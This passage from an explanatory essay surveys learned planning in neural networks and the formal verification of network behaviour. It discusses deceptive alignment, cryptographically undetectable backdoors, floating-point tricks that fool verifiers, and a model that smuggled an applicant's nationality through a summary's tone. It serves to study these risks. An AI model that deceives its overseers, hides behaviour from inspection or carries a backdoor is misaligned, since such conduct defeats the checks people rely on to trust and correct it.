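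A network might learn to recognise thousands of familiar patterns and return a stored response to each, or it might learn to work out a response by trying possibilities. The two methods have the same loss if they give the same answers on the training examples, and training favours the second if its answers are better. A function called `predict` may therefore contain learned planning.

### The 2019 argument

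*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave this worry its standard form. The paper calls a system an *optimiser* if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching for a good shape. Training is an optimiser, since it searches through possible weights. A network produced by training that runs a search of its own is a *mesa-optimiser*, from a Greek word for "below". No programmer writes down its objective, which is whatever happened to give good results in training.

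They give two main reasons why training might produce such a network. One is variety. Suppose an environment has N kinds of situation, and each needs a different response. Training has a budget of P bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate responses. It can spend f(x) bits on building a network that does x bits of search by itself, and divide the rest among ready-made responses. Each situation then gets

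(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. The x isn't divided by N, because the network applies its whole search to the situation it is in. For illustration, take P = 1,000 and f(x) = x².

| Kinds of situation | Bits for each, without search | Best amount of search | Bits for each, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 5 | 102.5 |
| 50 | 20 | 25 | 32.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 31.6 | 31.6 |

In a model by Hubinger and his co-authors, search hardly helps a network that faces ten kinds of situation, but a network that faces a thousand relies on it entirely. They call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications.

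The other reason is compression. A general method for getting through any maze is much shorter than a list of every turn in a long one. Training tends to produce simple functions, so a network might learn the general method even if its training data contain only one maze.

The same argument shows where learned search is unlikely. A table that stores a separate answer for every input can never be a mesa-optimiser, and noughts and crosses doesn't require search because a few fixed rules are enough for perfect play. A penalty on computing time favours ready-made responses, while memory that lasts from one step to the next favours search because the network can continue an unfinished calculation. This was all theory in 2019, and Hubinger and colleagues expected to see mesa-optimisation mainly in more advanced systems, though a DeepMind team had published a good candidate a few months earlier.

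### A puzzle solver with no planner

Sokoban is a computer game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. A conventional program would solve a level by simulating sequences of pushes.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, gave their agent neither a simulator nor a search procedure. Its loop amounts to this:

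```
1  memory = empty
2  repeat until the level is solved or time runs out:
3      action, memory = network(picture, memory)
4      carry_out(action)
```

Unlike Karnofsky's program, this one has no lines of code for predicting, scoring or comparing. The team trained the network by *model-free* reinforcement learning, which uses no model of the environment. The agent earned points for putting boxes on targets and finishing the level, and lost a little for every step.

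The network keeps a set of numbers for each square of the board and repeatedly updates them from the numbers of neighbouring squares. It runs its three layers three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation. This structure suits a game played on a grid, but nothing about it is specific to planning.

After a billion training steps on a set of 900,000 levels, the agent solved 99 per cent of levels it had never seen, compared with 84 per cent for an agent with built-in machinery for simulating the future. The team also held their agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that the network kept computing while the picture stayed the same. This raised the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by about 5 per cent. A fixed mapping from pictures to moves would gain nothing from seeing the same picture again.

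Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour alone, so a sceptic could still reply that the network had learned many rules of thumb that take several rounds of computation to settle.

### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested that reply by looking inside an agent of the same type. They define planning as forming possible sequences of future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on the evaluation.

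They used *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal numbers as input. In each layer, the network has 32 numbers g for every square. A probe calculates a score w_k · g for each of five possible answers to a question about the square. One probe predicts whether the next box to leave the square will go up, down, left or right, or whether no box will ever leave it. Another predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or whether it never will. A probe with 160 adjustable numbers is too simple to solve Sokoban, so if it predicts well, the network must have already computed most of the answer.

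The probes did much better than similar ones that were given only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels the arrows first followed a blocked route, then changed to a longer one that worked. When the team held the agent still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate over the fifteen extra passes through the network.

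A network can contain information that it never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plan. To make the network represent answer k for a square, they added the probe's own numbers to the network's:

g ← g + w_k

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Without any edits, the agent chose the short route. The researchers added "never" to squares on the short route and added a direction that led onto the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

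| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same, with random numbers | Box takes the long route | Same, with random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with random numbers varied widely between repetitions, but the probe's numbers worked better in every layer. This is strong evidence that the network acts on the plan that the probes read.

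These were hand-made levels with an obvious alternative. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tried a more precise edit on difficult standard levels. The edit sent a box in the chosen direction in 49 per cent of cases, and in 82.5 per cent at least one of the three alternative directions worked. Their probe also predicted at least 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps in advance.

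The researchers noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. The plan improved about 60 per cent faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. When the researchers held the agent still for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. They also trained versions that lost less reward by standing still than by walking, and these versions stood still in place of many of the circles. No programmer had written a rule about delay. The best explanation is that training had rewarded the network for delaying its first push until the plan was better.

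### How the plan forms

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from an overlapping team, explains much of the mechanism. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, each the size of the board. The team identified 59 of them as *path channels*. For example, a high number at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. When the researchers erased what these 59 grids carried over from the previous step, the solve rate dropped by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 per cent.

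The plan forms in roughly this way:

1. The network marks a few squares next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Certain weights extend each mark a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative numbers. The same weights pass these back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, each weakens the other until only the stronger remains.

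The weights in step 2 encode where a box ends up after a push. This is part of a world model, which the network learned without being given one or explicitly trained to form one. Guided by this explanation, the researchers multiplied these weights by 1.4, which enabled the network to solve a 40-by-40 level even though it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

The two papers disagree about whether this is search. The 2024 paper concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans, evaluate them and choose the best, because it found no record of each plan's value. The 2025 paper describes competing routes and a step that picks a winner, and concludes that mesa-optimisers which act in an environment now exist. The later paper has better evidence, since it traces the process through the weights and finds the same parts in four more networks. One can still argue over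 whether the strength of a path is an "objective" in the 2019 sense, but the exclusion argument doesn't depend on that. This network represents future moves, discards some that would fail and acts on the rest, and none of that is visible in the four lines of its loop.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero. It combines a search procedure with a network that suggests moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search and studied the network alone. The network passes each position through its 15 layers just once.

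They collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one, White gives up a knight, Black has to take it, and White mates with a rook. The network has separate numbers for every square, so the team could test which squares affected its choice of the knight move. They replaced the numbers for one square with those from a slightly different position, a method called *activation patching*, and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the right move.

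The network's choice of move depended heavily on the square where the rook would land two moves later. Patching the corresponding square in layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. Patching the most influential square with no special role in the puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 per cent to about 37. The team could also read the player's second move from the network's numbers with 92 per cent accuracy before the first move had been played.

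Cruz (2025) extended this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, finding information in the network about positions up to seven moves ahead and evidence that the network considers more than one line of play.

Leela's training encouraged look-ahead more directly than the Sokoban agent's did, since it rewarded the network for predicting which moves the search procedure would examine most. But that makes the case more relevant to designs with separate components, because Leela's designers had already supplied a planner and the network next to it still learned to look ahead.

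Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. They identified 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the end, sometimes even when it led to immediate checkmate. The look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but the late layers favoured safe play, and many of the solutions involved sacrificing a piece. When the researchers shifted the network's internal numbers away from this preference, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. The training objective would have given the correct move about 93 per cent of the weight on average, so it isn't the source of the fault.

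This result makes it harder to establish safety by inspection. Finding a planner inside a network isn't enough to predict what the network will do, and testing only its outputs can miss an ability that a fairly simple change would bring out.

### Rhymes and articles

Language models are trained mainly to predict the next piece of text, but at least one appears to plan ahead. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), the researchers found that the model had a representation of "rabbit" before it wrote the second line. When they altered this representation, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed.

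Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. A representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word (*forward planning*), and it must shape the words in between so that they lead up to that word (*backward planning*). Being able to predict a model's future output isn't enough to show that it plans. For example, one can predict many future outputs of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but the model doesn't need to plan to produce them.

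In their simplest test, a model completes the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", so the model has to settle on "accountant" before it can choose between "a" and "an". They tested open models from the Qwen-3 family. The smallest always wrote "a", while the one with 14 billion parameters got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right. When the researchers switched off the features that represented the coming noun, the models did worse on those cases. When they amplified the features in cases a model had got wrong, it did much better.

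The same models planned less when writing verse. Editing the rhyme at the end of the first line made the larger models end the second line with the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the words leading up to it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models had a rhyme ready, but mostly didn't choose the preceding words to lead to it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that probe results can easily overstate how much a model plans. They studied three families of open models, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. But patching at that point changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, where it worked up to 63 per cent of the time. The others kept drawing the rhyme from the last word of the first line, and the information at the line break had almost no effect. *What's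 the plan?* (2026), however, reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models, some with only a billion parameters. These studies use different measurements, so it is still unclear how common such planning is.

The evidence is weaker here than for Sokoban, and the plans are short. However, all these models are much less capable than the leading ones of late 2026, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size. They also suggest that ordinary text training might hold planning back because the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies the correct "an" and the model continues from there. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning on the model's own output, which removes this correction.

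### What the learned plans are for

These experiments show that a system can plan even if its designers gave it no planner, but not that such a system has aims opposed to its designers'. The Sokoban network plans how to put boxes on targets, and the chess network looks for winning moves.

The reward in Sokoban favours short solutions because each step reduces it. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network's path channels don't record how long a route is. The network takes the route whose two ends connect first. This is usually the shortest, but the researchers used the difference to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They call this small mismatch benign, and in this game it is. Still, the network has learned a preference that matches the reward in ordinary levels but not in unusual ones.

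The 2019 paper describes a more worrying version. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward, so training can't separate them. If the agent later enters a building with blue doors and red furniture, it may skilfully navigate to the furniture. In the extreme case, which the paper calls *deceptive alignment*, a network whose objective differs from the intended one behaves well during training because this serves its objective later. The network would need to represent its own training and have an objective that extends beyond it. Nothing in the Sokoban, chess or rhyming experiments resembles this.

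Bengio's case for the Scientist AI partly survives this evidence, because it allows the predictor to reason about plans. A network may have to search through a burglar's options to predict the next break-in, and that search needn't influence which forecast it gives. But Hubinger and colleagues thought it might, writing that a system that can reason about other optimisers can probably reuse the same machinery to optimise for itself. Calling a system a predictor doesn't establish whether it does this, which depends on its weights.

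### Do separate modules still help?

Byrnes argued about this with a commenter under his critique of LeCun's planner. He thought he could assume that such a system has one data structure called the world model and another called the critic. Each might be a trillion numbers that nobody can interpret. But he thought it still mattered that there were two, and that engineers knew where each was in memory, what it did and how training updated it. That knowledge would let them intervene in ways that a single large network doesn't allow.

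The commenter found the labels confusing because the part that proposes actions and the critic would both probably develop their own specialised world models and planning abilities. Values and planning could also end up in the world model unless designers prevented it. The commenter concluded that one should ignore the labels and look at the architecture and training methods.

Byrnes replied that he could call the reward function "function #5829" and still explain, step by step, why the system would be dangerous. The danger he had described arises when the planner plans and the critic judges, as their names suggest. He thought that a world model with a complete planning agent hidden inside it was an exotic failure, unlikely in this kind of system and possible to mitigate, though he added that this depended on details he didn't go into.

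The two disagreed less than they seemed to. Byrnes cares about the separation because of where a module sits and how training updates it, and these are facts about architecture and training. Suppose the engineers of the soup robot train its world model only on recorded video and never let the robot's task cost change the model's weights. Training then cannot directly reward the model for predictions that help lower that cost. The engineers can also test the model by itself on recordings it hasn't seen. These real advantages don't depend on the module's name, and would be the same if it were called function #5829.

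Leela is evidence for the commenter's warning. Its network and search procedure are clearly separate, but the network developed look-ahead because its training target came from the search. So one has to trace where a module's training signal comes from, as well as ask whether the module is separate. A world model that learns from recordings of people is under a weaker form of the same pressure, since many of the events it has to predict result from human planning.

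The 2019 paper suggested that designers might reduce the pressure toward learned planning by writing the search by hand and using the network only to supply the objective, which is roughly LeCun's arrangement. This may well make a learned planner less useful, but Leela shows that a network can still learn one.

### How much a network can compute at once

A more mathematical reply is that architecture limits what a network can compute, whatever its weights. Most language models are *transformers*. At each position in the text, a transformer layer can gather information from other positions and process it. A transformer with 60 layers performs 60 rounds of computation before it produces the next piece of text, whether the question is easy or hard. It can't finish a calculation that needs 61 rounds, each depending on the one before, until after it has produced that piece.

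William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, such a transformer can't solve arbitrarily large systems of linear equations, which ordinary programs do routinely.

This is an exclusion that really does hold for every setting of the weights. How much planning it excludes is another matter, because information can spread quickly. Imagine a text that lists one-way roads between towns in random order, with one road out of each town. One layer can link each town to the next. Another layer can join two of these links, so that each town now points two roads ahead, and the layers after that can reach four and then eight. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a transformer that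 searches through branching networks of this kind. With k layers, it can look ahead

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps, which is 9 steps for six layers and 129 for ten. The paper also proves that gradient-based training can find this solution if the training data contain suitable worked examples. The formula describes one construction, so other networks might see further or less far. But it suggests that the limit won't exclude short plans in a deep network. A scheme to mislead an inspector may take only two or three steps.

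The limit also applies only to a single pass. When a model writes out intermediate steps, it reads each piece of text back in before producing the next, so later rounds can build on earlier results. A model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 pieces of text can run a chain of up to 60,000 dependent rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers can solve every problem an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, if the number of written steps may grow polynomially with the input's length. The text serves as working memory, as the history does between calls in the agent loops of the previous sections.

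The Sokoban agent gets around its limit in a similar way. It has nine layers of computation per move, but its memory carries over between moves, so ten moves give it ninety layers. But more time doesn't remove every limit. Taufeeque and colleagues found that on simple but very long zigzag levels, the agent solved every board up to 15 by 15 and failed on larger ones, however long they let it compute.

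Depth limits are still useful to designers. If a plan is too long for a single pass, the model has to carry parts of it forward in text or some other memory, which people can inspect or restrict. Bengio's rule that the predictor keeps no memory between questions relies on the same idea. But it is difficult to recognise a plan in what the system carries forward. In the loan experiment, the model passed on an applicant's nationality through the tone of an ordinary summary. The Sokoban agent gained computing time by walking in circles, which would have looked like wasted moves to anyone watching the screen.

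## Proving what a trained network will not do

After training, a network's weights are fixed, so engineers can try to prove that no input in a given set leads to a forbidden output. They can do this whether or not the network has learned to plan, and they don't have to explain how it works.

### Computing with ranges of inputs

If f is the network, D a set of inputs and F a set of forbidden outputs, the statement to prove is

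for every x in D, f(x) is not in F

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes a common version for image classifiers. D contains every image close to a given picture, and the network must give them all the same label. A verifier returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It is *sound* if the property holds whenever it returns "true", so an unsound verifier may approve a dangerous network. It is *complete* if it returns "true" whenever the property holds, so an incomplete verifier may fail to approve a safe network.

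There are too many possible inputs to test one by one. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value may stay the same or move one step up or down, D contains about 10^1466 images. Verifiers therefore compute with whole ranges of values, a method called *bound propagation*.

In a small example network, the input x lies between 0 and 1, and two hidden units each compute ReLU(x), a common function that returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The output is the first unit minus the second, so it is always 0. A verifier that propagates simple intervals tracks only the range of each unit, which is 0 to 1. It therefore bounds the output between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds are correct but far too wide, because the verifier does not account for the fact that both units depend on the same x. If outputs above 0.5 are forbidden, the verifier returns "unknown" even though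 the network is safe.

Better verifiers keep a formula for each unit. On this range both units equal x, and x − x = 0. If x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, ReLU has a bend at 0 and no single straight line fits it, so the verifier encloses it between two lines:

x/2 ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

The difference between the units then lies between −0.5 and 0.5. To get the exact answer, the verifier splits the range at the bend. Below 0 both units are 0, and above 0 both equal x, so the difference is always 0. Most of the leading verifiers use this method, called *branch and bound*, which alternates between computing bounds and splitting wherever the bounds are too wide to decide.

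Splitting can take an enormous amount of computation, because each unit whose input might be positive or negative doubles the number of cases. With 300 such units, there are 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this growth as a major obstacle to verifying networks.

### Collision warnings for aircraft

The standard example of early success is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype used 45 small networks to advise when to turn. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of these networks with a method that splits a unit into cases only when it has to. The method could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could.

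Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers. Its five inputs describe the two aircraft's relative position, headings and speeds. Its five outputs score the possible advisories, and the one with the lowest score is chosen. One property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This is easy to write down because the inputs are physical quantities, so D is a range for each input.

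Ten such properties, four of which apply to all 45 networks, give 186 cases. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. An annual competition for verifiers still uses these cases and now allows 116 seconds for each, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

Szász and colleagues note that the 2017 work also proved that the problem is *NP-complete*. Roughly, this means that a counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a method that was fast on every network would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody knows one.

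The reason is that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose the puzzle requires "a or b or not c", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(c − a − b) returns 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds. Two more units for each variable compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or 1. The network adds all these up, and its output can reach 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so proving that the output never reaches 0 means proving that the puzzle is unsolvable. The competition includes 100 networks of this general kind to test the verifiers. The result concerns the worst case, and many real networks are much easier to verify.

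A correct advisory at one moment doesn't guarantee that two aircraft stay apart. To cover a whole flight, engineers can add a *certificate*, a function B that marks a state s as acceptable if B(s) ≤ 0. A verifier then has to prove two statements:

- every acceptable state satisfies the safety rule;
- from every acceptable state, the controller's action leads to another acceptable state.

Safety follows by induction, as it does for a shield, but both the controller and B may be neural networks. If the equations of motion are right, this extends a proof about outputs to a proof that certain effects will not occur. The competition's examples have two to six state variables and at most about 4,000 parameters.

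### The scale reached by 2026

In the July 2026 competition, the winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94 per cent, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Two researchers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

The networks and properties vary widely:

| Network | Parameters | Property |
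|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | suitable advice over a range of positions and speeds |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | same label if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
| Object recognition for indoor robots | 466,000–7.4 million | same label if the camera moves slightly, for example by 0.01 mm |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | same label if anything from one pixel to the whole image changes slightly |

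The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. A verifier may handle a very large network if only one pixel can change, because most units then stay on one side of their bend. The 94 per cent is not a general success rate, because participants vote on which benchmarks belong in the main track, and the designers of the two vision transformers kept them shallow and narrow to make verification feasible. The two transformers label only about 60 per cent of images correctly.

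Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it usually becomes less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images that ordinary networks label with well over 95 per cent accuracy, one network trained this way got 83.5 per cent right. The verifier could prove that the label was correct and stable under changes of up to 2/255 for 66.0 per cent of images. A similar network, tested with changes of up to 8/255, got 57.2 per cent right, and the verifier could prove the same for 35.5 per cent of images.

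Verifiers also contain mistakes. Eight of the thirteen programs, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require a proof that a separate program can check.

### Pieces of language models

Ladner and Althoff (2026) write in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that, for language models, verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They instead verified individual layers, mainly in GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

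Researchers often study a language model through a *replacement network*, which imitates one layer but has units with readable labels, such as "cultivating a pathogen". To check a reasoning exclusion, an auditor could watch these labels for dangerous thoughts. But in one example, slightly rewording a request changed the dominant labels to ones about workplace culture, so the auditor would have let the request through.

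Ladner and Althoff calculated how far a layer's replacement can differ from the original within a region around a sentence. For GPT-2, the guaranteed limit on this difference was large and grew in later layers. Retraining one replacement with verification in mind reduced the limit by about 90 per cent, but only two or three of the 20 most active features provably stayed in the top 20 for every input in the region. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose next-word prediction changed for 21 per cent of paraphrases that replaced a single word.

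*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves statements about GPT-2's *attention heads*, the components that select which earlier words to use. Two heads had seemed to do the same job of finding a repeated name. In 60 test sentences, one provably kept its target under small changes to the input every time, while the other did so in only 1.7 per cent of cases. The proofs can therefore reveal differences that ordinary inspection misses. But the permitted changes were so small that even changes two to four times as large would cover only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest one-word substitution. Apart from the original sentence, each proof therefore covers only inputs that no text produces.

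### Ideal arithmetic and real hardware

Most verifiers prove statements about exact real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes out as 0, because the format can't represent 2^24 + 1. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, the answer is 1. The order of operations can also change the result, and graphics processors may add the same numbers in different orders.

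To exploit this, Szász and colleagues put a unit that computes such a sum into a classifier of handwritten digits and connected it so that a change in the sum would produce wrong labels. The network got 98.11 per cent of images right in one precision and 0.11 per cent in the other. Another version reacted to the order of addition. On the same graphics processor, it got 0.11 per cent of images right when it processed them one at a time and 98.11 per cent when it processed ten together. None of the ten verifier set-ups they tested detected the precision trick or the hardest version of the order trick.

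These networks were deliberately sabotaged. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the output only slightly, and a proof still holds if it leaves a margin larger than the rounding error. But that requires a bound on the error for every order in which the hardware might do the arithmetic, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is intractable in general. The problem is manageable if the hardware always uses the same known order, because the verifier can then follow it step by step.

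### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that a secret signal in the input switches on. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can hide one from every efficient test. The theorem comes in two versions, both of which rest on standard cryptographic assumptions:

- For any model, the trainer can produce a backdoored version that no efficient algorithm can tell from the original by querying it.
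- For certain training methods that use random features, no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor even with full access to the architecture, the weights and the training data.

"Efficient" here means, as usual in cryptography, that the running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the secret key. The theorem implies that no verifier can be both complete and efficient on every network an adversary might supply. A complete verifier with unlimited time could still find the backdoor, so the theorem is consistent with the successes on small networks.

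The result matters most to a buyer who lets someone else train a model. It doesn't show that ordinary training creates such backdoors by accident, and the version with full access doesn't cover language models. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors from poisoned training data are a different kind. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, who helped prove the theorem, have since worked with others on removing a backdoor without first detecting it. An action filter outside the network is another defence.

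### Writing down what is unsafe

The designers of ACAS Xu could state what the network must not do in terms of distances and speeds. Nobody can write a similar rule in terms of pixels, so most proofs about image classifiers concern small changes to a picture that a person has already labelled. These proofs show that the classifier's label stays the same under those changes, but they don't cover any other pictures.

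Some researchers get around this by attaching a second network that generates the camera image. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera. The combined network takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that vary the surroundings, then generates the image and computes the steering command. The verifier can then cover a range of positions. The proof applies only to images the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover puddles on the taxiway if the generator never draws them.

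A benchmark for chatbots involves a similar compromise. In one task, a small classifier must recognise when a user asks whether the chatbot is human. The designers paraphrased each question, turned the paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers and drew a box around them. The verifier proves that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the much larger network that turns sentences into numbers.

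"Harmful" and "misleading" are even harder to specify formally. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) state in *BEAVER* that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so every evaluation has to choose a test that a computer can carry out. If that test is another trained network, a proof shows only that the second network would not classify the first network's output as harmful.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

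Computability theory sets a different kind of limit. Some properties of a program depend only on what it computes. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, then by Rice's theorem (1953) no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has the property.

The proof relies on Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program M and input w, whether M ever finishes on w. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the standard argument. For an illustration, suppose someone had a perfect checker for the property "never opens the valve". From any M and w, one could write this program:

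```
1  run M on w
2  open_valve()
```

If M never finishes, the program never reaches line 2. Since M can't open the valve itself, the checker's answer would reveal whether M finishes, and Turing proved that no program can determine that in every case.

Rice's theorem rules out a general test but not a proof about a particular program. For example, we can prove that the water tank's shield never lets the tank overflow as long as its model is right. A single pass through a network always finishes, and on a real computer it has finitely many possible inputs, so a program with enough time could answer the question about its outputs. The same is true of an agent loop that stops after 50 rounds and has limits on its memory and inputs. The obstacle in these cases is the amount of computation required. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) goes further and argues that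 Rice's theorem can't in general settle whether we can decide if an arbitrary machine is moral or contained.

Designers can also restrict themselves to programs that are easy to prove things about. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue from Rice's theorem that no test can sort all AI models into aligned and unaligned, but that designers can build infinitely many provably aligned systems from a finite set of provably aligned operations. They want alignment to come from the architecture instead of a later check, and they would require every system to stop after a finite number of steps.

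This is a more careful form of the exclusion argument because it requires a proof for each operation. It also requires a proof that the property survives when operations are combined. A shield has this second proof, since every permitted action keeps the system in the winning region. "Reveals no individual salary" doesn't survive combination, because the two averages in the office example were harmless separately but revealed a salary together. Nobody has a list of operations that can be combined only in honest ways. Requiring a program to stop helps make questions about it answerable, but the program can still do damage before it stops.

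In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) tried to make a network the size of GPT-2 easier to verify on one task, choosing a single or double closing quotation mark to match the opening one. Somani removed a mathematical operation that is hard to verify, replaced selected attention heads with short programs and retrained only the parts that read the programs' results. A verifier then proved that the resulting circuit chose correctly for all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. For a similar task with brackets, the only exact circuit needed all 144 attention heads. Somani concludes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify". The quotation-mark proof covers the rebuilt circuit on those 1,280 prompts, not the original model.

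### What testing can establish

Developers who can't prove a property usually test for it. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of a clean record satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, this gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n. After a thousand trials without a failure, one can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. (The bound for the robust shields was nearer 3.7/n, because it divided the permitted error between the two ends of an interval.)

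Three million trials without a failure lower the bound on the failure rate to one in a million. If the system handles ten million requests a day, that still allows ten failures a day. The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, so it doesn't cover inputs chosen by an attacker. A backdoor triggered by a long secret signal would almost certainly never show up in random tests.

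BEAVER, a program by Wadhwa and colleagues, calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that a language model's answer to a single prompt will pass an automatic test. It can do this because a language model gives the probability of every possible next piece of text. The program extends the most probable unfinished answer first and tests each finished one. If the answers that have passed so far have a total probability of 0.90, those that have failed 0.04, and the unexplored ones 0.06, then the probability of an acceptable answer is between 0.90 and 0.96. Unlike an estimate from samples, this interval is certain, and it narrows as the search continues.

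BEAVER works on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, far more than any network in the verification competition. So far it has mainly proved that specific prompts are dangerous. When Wadhwa and colleagues tested for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic language, BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method did with the same budget. A guarantee for one prompt doesn't cover other prompts, so they sample prompts to draw conclusions about many of them, and the result again depends on how they choose the sample.

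### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose making proofs the basis for deploying powerful systems. Bengio is one of the authors. The approach has three parts:

- a world model, written as mathematics;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

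One approach draws on Eric Drexler's idea of separating specification, problem-solving and checking. This avoids some of the difficulties of verifying large networks, because the proof can be about what a network produces rather than the network itself. For example, an AI system might design a controller for the water tank and supply a proof that the tank never overflows. If a small, trusted program checks the proof and finds it valid, the controller is safe according to the model of the tank, even if the system that designed it is too large to verify or contains a backdoor.

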